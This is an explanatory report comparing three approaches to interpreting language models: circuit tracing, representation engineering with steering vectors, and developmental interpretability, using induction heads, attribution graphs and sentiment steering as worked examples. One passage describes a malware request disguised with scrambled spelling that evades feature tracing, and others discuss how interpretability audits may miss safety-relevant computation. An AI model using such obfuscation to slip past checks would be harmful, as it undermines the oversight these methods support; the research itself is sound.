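# Developmental interpretability and representation engineering as alternatives to circuit-level interpretability

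## What is inside a trained network, and three ways to study it

Circuit-level interpretability, representation engineering and developmental interpretability are three research programmes that study the internal workings of artificial neural networks. They all start from the problem that developers write the procedure by which a network learns, but not the computation it ends up performing. That computation depends on the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts in small steps until the network does well on its training data. Reading through these numbers does not explain how the network works.

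*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that two models can behave identically on a set of tests but compute their answers differently, and that one may rely on shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar inputs. Test scores alone do not distinguish the two models. An account of their internals might, but researchers disagree about what it should describe. Some trace how the network's parts connect, others ask which concepts the overall pattern of activity encodes, and a third group studies how the structure formed during training.

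### From tokens to a prediction

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer language model receives a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this process in a form that suits interpretability, and later researchers have largely kept that description.

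The model begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In a small model the vector has hundreds of entries, and in a large one it can have tens of thousands. The stream then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 96). Each layer consists of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and both do their work by addition. If r is the stream as it enters the layer, then

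r′ = r + Attention(r)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

and r″ goes on to the next layer. After the last one, an unembedding step turns the vector at each position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. The two equations omit a rescaling step, layer normalisation, most of which the neighbouring weights can absorb.

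The final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the attention layers and MLPs, so a researcher can split a prediction into contributions from individual parts. These contributions are not independent, because later parts take the outputs of earlier parts as input.

Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and heads are the only parts that move information from one token position to another. A head computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with a key vector at that position and at every earlier one. The better the match, the larger the weight the head gives to that position, and the weights sum to one. The head then takes a weighted average of a third set of vectors, called values, and adds a transformed version of it to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from and what it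 copies are separable, since different weights determine each. An MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back down.

A transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A transformer needs attention heads to use earlier text in its predictions.

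### Activations, directions and features

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and token position for a given input. Much of the field's vocabulary is geometric because an activation with d entries is also a point in d-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space along which some concept is thought to vary. The dot product measures how far an activation lies along a direction. For example, the activation (3, 1) lies 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

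Some neurons respond to a single concept, such as "blue" or "French", but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. In the residual stream, individual entries have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the numbers in the entries would change but the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers are therefore interested in directions, which don't have to line up with single entries. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and researchers often identify it with a direction. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any geometric structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept, but they also require that changing the structure changes the behaviour associated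 with the concept.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. If φ is the direction for some concept and h is an activation, the dot product φ·h should measure roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h should shift the model's behaviour to match. On the strong version of the hypothesis every concept works this way, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

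h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

with weights α that depend on the input. On the weak version only some concepts do.

The evidence for the weak version is much stronger. Probes, simple and usually linear classifiers that read a property from activations, succeed for a wide range of models and concepts, and adding a single direction can change behaviour in a targeted way. The evidence against the strong version includes concepts that lie along curved surfaces in activation space and others that several interacting subspaces encode jointly. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. Much of what follows depends on how far one trusts it.

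A second hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more features than its space has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a network could represent far more than d features by using directions that are merely close to perpendicular. The features would then interfere with each other. For example, if three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart, a reading along any one of them also picks up minus one half of the strength of each of the other two. In thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller, and if only a few features are active at a time, the errors seldom accumulate. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since many features would have to share each neuron. It is not the only possible explanation, however, because Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even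 though the network had at least as many neurons as features.

A network represents features, and it uses circuits to get from one representation to another. A circuit is a set of network components, with the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. More formally, if we draw everything the network computes as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is a part of that graph. Its nodes may be whole attention heads and MLPs, or individual features. Researchers usually test whether a component belongs to a circuit by ablating it, which means removing or replacing its output, and measuring how the network's behaviour changes.

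### Loss, landscape and checkpoints

All of this describes a network after training. During training, the model predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and the loss measures how badly it does. The loss for a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Gradient descent then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the average loss on a batch of text, and the process repeats.

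The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters. It can be pictured as a terrain with a horizontal dimension for each parameter and the loss as its height, and training as a path downhill. Many different parameter settings compute exactly the same function. Rotating the residual stream, for example, changes a great many parameters but no predictions, so the loss stays constant throughout the rotation. Regions of low loss therefore tend to be extended valleys, some much roomier than others. The mathematics behind developmental interpretability is largely a way of measuring how roomy these valleys are.

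A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training. With a series of checkpoints, a researcher can apply any interpretability tool to the same network at different stages of training. Some public model families, such as Pythia, come with intermediate checkpoints and a public training corpus, so researchers can do this kind of study without training a model from scratch.

### A running example: the induction head

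When token B follows token A in a text and A later appears again, B is a sensible guess for the next token. Language models make this guess, and certain attention heads are responsible for much of it. The guess resembles inductive reasoning, since B followed A before and may well do so again, so Elhage and colleagues named these heads induction heads.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests for induction heads by showing a model a sequence of random tokens twice. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends back to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one ("prefix matching") and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to ("copying"). Because the tokens are random, the model can't use patterns from its training data to predict which comes next and has to rely on the earlier occurrence.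 The same heads also work on ordinary prose. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "sat".

The rule applies whatever A and B are, so it is an algorithm rather than a memorised table of word pairs. It may also matter beyond literal repetition. Language models predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start, which Olsson and colleagues call in-context learning. They proposed that induction heads produce most of this effect. Their evidence was causal for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large models.

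Olsson and colleagues defined the head by its behaviour because analysing weights directly is much harder in large models with MLPs. Their definition is also useful for this report because it does not favour any one way of explaining the head.

### What each programme would ask about it

A researcher who works on circuits would ask which heads compute the prediction and how they connect. They would score every head on prefix matching and copying, ablate the highest-scoring heads, and check whether the probability of B falls. To find B, a head has to recognise a position whose *previous* token was A, but a token's embedding contains no information about its neighbours. Some earlier component must have put that information into the stream. Elhage and colleagues traced the behaviour to a pair of heads in different layers, which is why a model with a single attention layer does not develop it.

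A researcher using representation engineering would look for the direction that carries the behaviour. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) takes representations as the basic unit of analysis and sets aside the mechanisms underneath. In this example, the researcher would run the model on texts that have begun to repeat themselves and on matched texts that have not, then subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other. The difference is a candidate direction. The researcher could use it to detect repetition, by taking dot products with new activations, or as a steering vector, by adding it to the stream while the model runs to see whether the model starts to repeat itself. Induction fits this approach awkwardly, though, because B is a different token in every text. A fixed direction could at best encode that a repeat is under way, and could not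 supply the token to copy. Zou and colleagues were interested in other targets, such as honesty, emotion and power-seeking, for which nobody knows what step-by-step algorithm to look for.

Developmental interpretability would study when the head formed and why. The simplest way to find out when is to repeat the random-token test at every checkpoint and see when the model begins to pass, which happens in a short window early in training. Explaining why is harder, because it requires some account of what in the training data favored the new structure and how the loss landscape around the network's parameters changed as the structure appeared. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) used the induction head as one of their two main motivating examples. They hoped that many structures form in distinct transitions like this one, and that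 researchers could understand a finished network by understanding its transitions one at a time.

### Names, dates and disputed borders

Barez and colleagues date the circuits programme to 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues set out to explain neural networks as features joined by understandable algorithms. That early work dealt with vision models, and Elhage and colleagues extended it to transformers at the end of 2021. Hoogland and colleagues introduced the name "developmental interpretability" in July 2023, after a meeting between researchers in AI alignment and in singular learning theory, the theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. They took the name from developmental biology, which explains an organism by how it develops from an embryo. Also in 2023, Zou and colleagues gave the name "representation engineering" to an existing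 practice. Others had trained probes for years and had recently begun to add vectors to activations.

Researchers disagree about where the boundaries between the three programmes lie. Zou and colleagues present representation engineering as a top-down alternative to mechanistic interpretability, by which they mean the bottom-up study of neurons and circuits. Hoogland and colleagues draw a similar contrast, although they describe mechanistic interpretability as their inspiration. Barez and colleagues instead cover all three programmes in a single survey of mechanistic interpretability. They count work as mechanistic if it engages with a model's internals and supports its claims by intervening on those internals. Steering and ablation meet this definition, but a probe meets it only if someone also changes the activation along the probe's direction and shows that the model's behaviour changes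 too.

The term "developmental interpretability" has two meanings. Hoogland and colleagues tied it to singular learning theory and to phase transitions as that theory defines them. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) uses it for nearly any study of a model's internals over the course of training, with probing and circuit analysis among the methods. The wider meaning also covers the work of Olsson and colleagues, who belong to the circuits tradition, because they based their case on 34 transformers that they followed throughout training.

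## The case for tracing circuits

Researchers who trace circuits want to know the steps by which a network gets from an input to an output. They value such an account because they can test its causal claims by changing one step and checking whether later steps change as predicted. They also expect it to indicate how the network will behave on inputs nobody has tried, including inputs on which it will fail. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) note in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that nobody can guarantee how a deep network will behave outside the conditions of its training. They hope that even a substantially incomplete account will help with tasks such as finding inputs that break the model.

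Tracing circuits may also help researchers discover mechanisms they didn't anticipate. A probe can only look for a concept that someone has already thought of. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) point out that training may produce mechanisms nobody expected. They expect that finding the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, especially as models become more capable, so they want tools that assume as little as possible about what is inside the model.

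### Removing and replacing activations

The simplest intervention is ablation. A researcher can set a component's output to zero, but later parts of the network may never have received a zero from it and may malfunction for that reason alone. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs partly avoids this problem. Activation patching uses a value that the model computed on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a different run.

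*PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the first prompt, runs the second, and overwrites the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one. If the output moves toward "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere. Researchers often measure the change with the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". A full experiment repeats the patch across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts.

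The choice of replacement determines what the experiment tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", after which the model gives another number a probability of 88.1%. When they corrupted the input to either of two attention heads, this probability fell to 82.5% for one and 83.9% for the other. When they patched in activations from a prompt with a different number, it stayed at about 88%. They suspect that these heads register that a number is present, but not which number it is.

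Patching one component at a time can also miss components that matter only in combination. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much this misses in an idealised setting, where affine maps (linear maps plus a constant) connect the components and the possible interactions are cubic polynomials. Patching one site at a time cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of this class of hypotheses with two sites and 71.4% with five.

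Duplication causes a different problem, because it can hide a head's importance when that head is removed. Suppose five heads always cast the same vote and the majority decides. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each looks dispensable, and a proposed circuit with only three of the five would pass a sufficiency test perfectly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a similar example to warn that their scores measure whether a circuit is sufficient, not whether it is complete. A backup head, which contributes only when another head's output is missing, can hide the other head's role in the same way. Olsson and colleagues raise a related concern about their own ablations. If two heads do similar work and one is removed, the normalisation before the logits rescales what remains, which can mask the removed head's importance.

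Path patching tests connections as well as components. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, one can break a transformer's computation into many paths, each running from the input through some sequence of heads and MLPs. A hypothesis names the paths that matter. The researcher runs the model on one text but feeds a different text into all the other paths, and if the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. The score is

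proportion explained = 1 − U / T

where U is the average absolute change in loss when the supposedly unimportant paths carry the wrong text, and T is the same average when every path under study does.

### The induction circuit, step by step

The induction head is the standard example of a circuit that researchers have worked out this way. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model should predict "Sally". A two-layer attention-only model does this in two steps.

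The previous-token head, in the first layer, acts at the position of "Sally". It attends to the token just before, "Aunt", and adds a vector to the residual stream that encodes "the previous token was Aunt". The induction head, in the second layer, acts at the final "Aunt". Its query encodes "Aunt" and best matches the key at "Sally", which encodes "the previous token was Aunt". The head therefore attends to "Sally", copies its information, and raises its logit.

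In symbols, let xⱼ be the embedding of the token at position j, and let M be the matrix that the previous-token head applies to what it copies. After the first layer, the stream at position j is roughly xⱼ + M xⱼ₋₁. With query and key matrices Q and K, the induction head's attention score from position i to position j is then

score(i, j) = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) + (Q xᵢ) · (K M xⱼ₋₁)

The second term helps find what came *after* an earlier occurrence of the current token, because training has shaped the matrices so that this term is large when the token at j − 1 is the same as the token at i. The first term does not help with this, because it compares the current token with the token at j itself. A model with one attention layer has only the first term.

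If this is right, one-layer models lack induction heads only because their keys contain nothing about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture. They gave each head a trainable number s between 0 and 1 that blends each key with the one before it:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

With this change, one-layer models showed the sharp improvement in in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. When the researchers removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared.

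Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the two-step account more strictly in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. One head in the model acted as a previous-token head and two acted as induction heads. When they kept only the paths that the minimal account requires, 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect on ordinary web text survived.

They then looked for what was missing. Some first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so the induction heads can also read tokens through them. Including those paths raised the score to 48.6%. Allowing the match to cover the last three tokens raised it to 55.2%. One of the two heads also made *any* earlier token more likely to recur, whatever had preceded it, which they call "parroting". Including the paths responsible raised the score to 73.5%. The measure is demanding because it counts every change in loss, including changes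 that improve the prediction. But the result suggests that the textbook account of the mechanism is correct but omits much of what these heads do.

Ablations in larger models gave similar results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on synthetic sequences. Removing the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the largest perform much worse than before, while removing an equal number of other heads had little or no effect. But in the three models examined in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), learning a task from a few worked examples depended more on "function-vector" heads, which carry information about the task, than on induction heads. Induction heads mattered more for the measure Olsson and colleagues had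 used, the gap in loss between early and late tokens.

### From heads to features

A single head can do several unrelated things, and so can a single neuron, so many researchers now build circuits from features instead. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that decomposes activations into many features, few of them active at once. For an activation h, a basic SAE computes

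f = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = D f

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and each column of D is that feature's direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on active features. Nobody tells the SAE which features to find, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one means, mainly by reading the texts on which it is active.

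An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how an MLP turns one set of features into another. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper behind the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, used a cross-layer version. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. This shortens the paths that people have to follow. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

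The substitution is far from exact. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, the error was about 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the smaller model's MLPs, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's in half of the cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy ones.

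To study a particular prompt, they correct the replacement so that it reproduces the original's activations exactly. They add an "error node" wherever the transcoder is off, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values from the original run. Every direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, and an attribution graph displays these effects. If a source feature s has activation aₛ and connects to a target feature t with weight w, the edge between them has strength

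A = aₛ × w

The edges into a feature add up to its total input, which must exceed a threshold for the feature to activate. Graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so an algorithm prunes them. It typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. A person then groups the remaining features that have related meanings.

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with a question that takes two steps to answer. Asked to name the capital of the state that Dallas is in, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin", which is consistent with the model having memorised the answer. To check that the two-step route is real, the researchers suppressed the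 "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

### How a model plans a rhyme

The best-known case from the same study is about poetry. Asked for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model wrote the line word by word and chose a rhyme only at the end.

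In the graph, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line and influenced the words before it. For example, the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", which helped produce the word "like".

Several interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model rewrote the line so that it ended naturally in "habit". They also tried suppressing both planned words and adding a feature for "green", one token position at a time. This changed the final word only at the line break, which is especially informative because a crude push toward a word might have worked at any position. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25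 other poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder failed to capture such features in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan. Still, this is a good example of what circuit researchers hope to gain from starting with a model's low-level components, since the researchers had guessed the wrong mechanism and discovered their error from the graph.

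### Coverage and cost

Cases like this are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attention is a large gap in the method because the graphs take attention patterns as given. They can show what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the "Aunt Sally" sentence, the graph linked the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but left out the match with "Aunt". The method thus fails on the circuit that made the programme well known, and they accept that one could call this a regression. Similarly, on multiple-choice questions, the graph connects the letter of the right answer to the output without explaining how the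 model identified that answer as correct.

Error nodes are another gap. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace how the model had recognised the request. This is a problem for using circuits for safety, because attackers often rely on unusual inputs.

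The features may also be poor units for building circuits, because they partly reflect the tool used to find them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split the concept into narrower features, and larger transcoders split it further. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds as a failure mode of SAEs, meaning that training again on the same activations from a different random start can produce different features.

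A replacement model could reproduce the original model's activations perfectly but compute them differently, so Ameisen and colleagues compared how the two models responded to the same perturbation. The responses were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs did better at ranking how strongly features influence one another, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted influence and the measured effect of ablation.

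Tracing circuits takes skilled labour. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, with further time for validation. They consider this little effort. Training the transcoder takes substantial resources but only has to be done once, whereas a researcher who guesses and probes has to do more work after every wrong guess. They also compare their tools to a microscope, which is worth having if it reveals real things, even if it doesn't reveal everything. This is a fair defence of the method for making discoveries but a weaker one for safety audits, about which they are cautious themselves. They think there is a very significant chance that the current method would miss the computation that matters, so a search that found nothing would be only modest evidence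 that a model is safe. Whether safety work needs explanations this detailed is a separate dispute.

Language models may soon do some of the labour. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a pipeline in which they group and label the features in a graph. The annotations were useful, but the pipeline covered only one model and a limited set of tasks, and it ignored the position of each feature and the flow of influence between features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that processes images as well as text, but still needed human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

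### Networks built to be traced

Another response is to train networks whose circuits are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each one, searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform it with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

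One task was to decide whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a bracket detector.
2. An attention head averages the detector over all the tokens so far and treats the result as the depth of nesting.
3. A second head applies a threshold to this average. If it is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets.

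The model counts brackets by averaging, which is unreliable, and Gao and colleagues used this to predict how it would fail. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make a flat list look nested. A very long nested list should lower the average, since two brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1 but two in 200 give 0.01, and so make the list look flat. Both kinds of input fooled the model, and the second also fooled dense models of similar ability. This is some of the clearest evidence that knowing a circuit can reveal how a model will behave on new inputs, though the task is very simple.

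The approach takes a lot of labor and compute. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a researcher-day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, and the team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way, and suggest instead training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations, and restricting the sparse model to a narrow but important domain such as deception. In an early trial on a four-layer dense model, they altered the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a string with the wrong mark.

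*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. Applying the same analysis to dense models would require a better way of dividing up their parameters, which nobody has yet found. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

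## The case for working with directions: representation engineering

Some researchers study networks at a different level because circuits are difficult to trace. Zou and colleagues argue that complex systems are often easier to understand from the top down. Deriving human psychology from neurotransmitters, or working out what a computer program does from the individual instructions the processor executes, is possible in principle but rarely useful. They think the same is true of neural networks, so they study patterns of activity across populations of neurons.

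### Why start from the top?

Zou and colleagues model their approach on the "Hopfieldian" side of a debate in cognitive neuroscience, which David Barack and John Krakauer described in 2021. On this view, cognition is a product of representational spaces, which large populations of neurons implement together. On the opposing "Sherringtonian" view, cognition results from connections between individual neurons, and explaining it means tracing those connections. Zou and colleagues see circuits research as the Sherringtonian view applied to machines. They say this view has explained simple mechanisms in the brain but worked less well for more complex phenomena.

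The analogy is imperfect because neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of a brain's neurons and rarely know exactly how they connect, while anyone with a network's weights can inspect every connection. Tracing connections might therefore work better in networks than it has in brains.

Zou and colleagues also argue that complex systems are hard to control through low-level mechanisms, because changing one often has diffuse and unexpected effects elsewhere. Safety engineers commonly work from the top down for this reason. Zou and colleagues also doubt that circuits could fully explain neural networks even in principle, because some networks keep working when researchers remove entire layers. This argument is weaker, because such robustness suggests that networks contain a lot of redundancy, and circuits can still describe redundant mechanisms. Circuit researchers already know about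 redundancy from backup heads. Zou and colleagues do not want circuits research to stop, and they hope that bottom-up and top-down work will eventually meet.

Working with directions also takes fewer resources than tracing circuits. Finding a direction typically takes between 5 and 128 examples and no training of the model, while circuit tracing in a large model may need a transcoder with millions of features. However, the researcher usually has to name the concept in advance.

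### Reading a concept from activations

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers and finds a common sequence in them. Researchers identify how a model represents a concept, express that representation as a mathematical object such as a vector, and use the object to control the model.

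Zou and colleagues call their method for identifying directions "linear artificial tomography", by analogy with brain scans. It begins with prompts that bring out the concept. To find a direction for happiness, a researcher would show the model descriptions of different situations and ask it to consider the amount of happiness in each. When Zou and colleagues left out this request, their readings became much less accurate.

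Studying honesty requires a different experimental design, because a model can process a text about lying without lying itself. Researchers therefore give the model the same text twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest.

The researcher then records activations at a chosen layer. For a concept, Zou and colleagues usually use the last token of the prompt, the only position with access to the whole text. For a behaviour such as honesty, they record activations at every token of the response. The researcher must then extract a direction from the resulting sets of positive activations a⁺ and negative activations a⁻.

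The simplest way is to subtract one average from the other:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the means of the two sets. This is the difference of means.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Zou and colleagues apply it to the differences within pairs, dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻. Because PCA measures variation around the average, it would ignore a shift that all the pairs share, so they reverse the sign of every other difference first. The average is then close to zero, and PCA chooses the unit vector v that maximises

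average of (v·dᵢ)² = (v·m)² + variance of v·dᵢ

where m is the mean of the original differences. The answer has no sign, since v and −v fit equally well. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, resolves this by checking which class has the higher average projection and flipping v if necessary.

The remaining common method is to train a probe. A logistic regression probe estimates the probability that an activation a is positive as

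P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

and training adjusts w and b to classify the examples as well as possible. The weight vector w serves as the direction. There are many variants of all these methods. For example, *Steering Awareness* (2025) includes one that replaces the mean with the geometric median, which is less sensitive to outliers.

### Changing the activations

With a direction in hand, the most common intervention is to add it to an activation h while the model runs:

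h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. To remove the component of h along a unit vector v, one subtracts its projection:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

For example, suppose a model's activations had only two entries and we wanted to change the sentiment of restaurant reviews. Positive reviews have a mean activation of (4, 4) and negative ones a mean of (1, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is v = (0.6, 0.8).

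Now the model processes a new review, with activation h = (2, 1). The reading is h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The positive mean reads 5.6 and the negative mean 0.6, so the halfway point is 3.1 and the new review counts as negative. Adding the direction with α = 3 gives

h′ = (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

which reads 5.0, close to a typical positive review. If later layers use this direction, the model should continue the review more favourably. With α = 10 the activation would be (8, 9), which reads 12, far beyond anything in the examples. The later layers may never have received such an input, which is one reason why strong steering tends to produce worse text.

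Projection gives h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of zero. A neutral review would have a reading of 3.1, not zero, because the two classes are not centred on the origin. Projection therefore moves the review past neutral, to a reading below even that of the average negative review.

Both operations have to run every time the model does. Zou and colleagues also trained the change into the model. They froze the original weights and trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, to minimise the distance between the adapted model's activation and the target h + αv. Once a developer merges the adapter into the original weights, running the adapted model takes no more computation than running the original.

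### When a good reading makes a poor control

The three extraction methods can give quite different directions. Suppose the first entry in the restaurant example also depends on the length of the review, so that within each class it has a variance of 9, while the second entry has a variance of 1. Suppose also that the variation is normally distributed and independent between entries, and that the reviews in each pair have nothing else in common. With enough data, the methods would give these unit vectors:

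| Method | Direction |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | (0.60, 0.80) |
| PCA on pair differences | (0.82, 0.57) |
| Logistic regression probe | (0.08, 1.00) |

The probe weights each entry by its shift divided by its variance, here 3/9 and 4/1, so it nearly ignores the noisy first entry. This makes it the best of the three methods at telling the classes apart. But positive and negative reviews also differ in the first entry, and adding the probe's direction barely changes it. PCA gives that entry too much weight because of its noise. If the paired reviews had the same length, the noise would cancel within each pair and PCA would agree with the difference of means, so matching prompts closely is worth the effort. Zou and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they used PCA on very few examples. A small fraction of runs did much worse than average because the examples happened to share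 a superficial feature.

They also compared the methods on a real model, Llama 2 13B Chat, using pairs of scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. They checked whether each direction could classify new scenarios, whether adding and subtracting it changed the sentiment of the model's continuations, and whether removing it lowered the model's accuracy. Logistic regression classified best but had little or no effect on the continuations. The difference of means did best overall. A direction taken from contrasting prompts did well at classification and steering, but removing it did not noticeably change the model's accuracy. High classification accuracy alone therefore does not show that the model uses the information.

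Wehner and colleagues found seven papers that compared ways of extracting a direction, and the difference of means performed best in six. One of these papers also found that this method did the most damage when applied to examples that were already positive.

A better extraction method may not always be enough to make steering work. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that activations can reveal hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up, without giving researchers a way to correct them. Its steering direction was already a difference of means, but the experiment added it at only one layer and one token position, so a broader intervention might have done better.

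### The first steering experiments

Most of these methods date from 2023. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that two short prompts can be enough to steer a model. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's at one layer, and adds a multiple of this difference vector to the activations near the start of another prompt. GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) ordinarily continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

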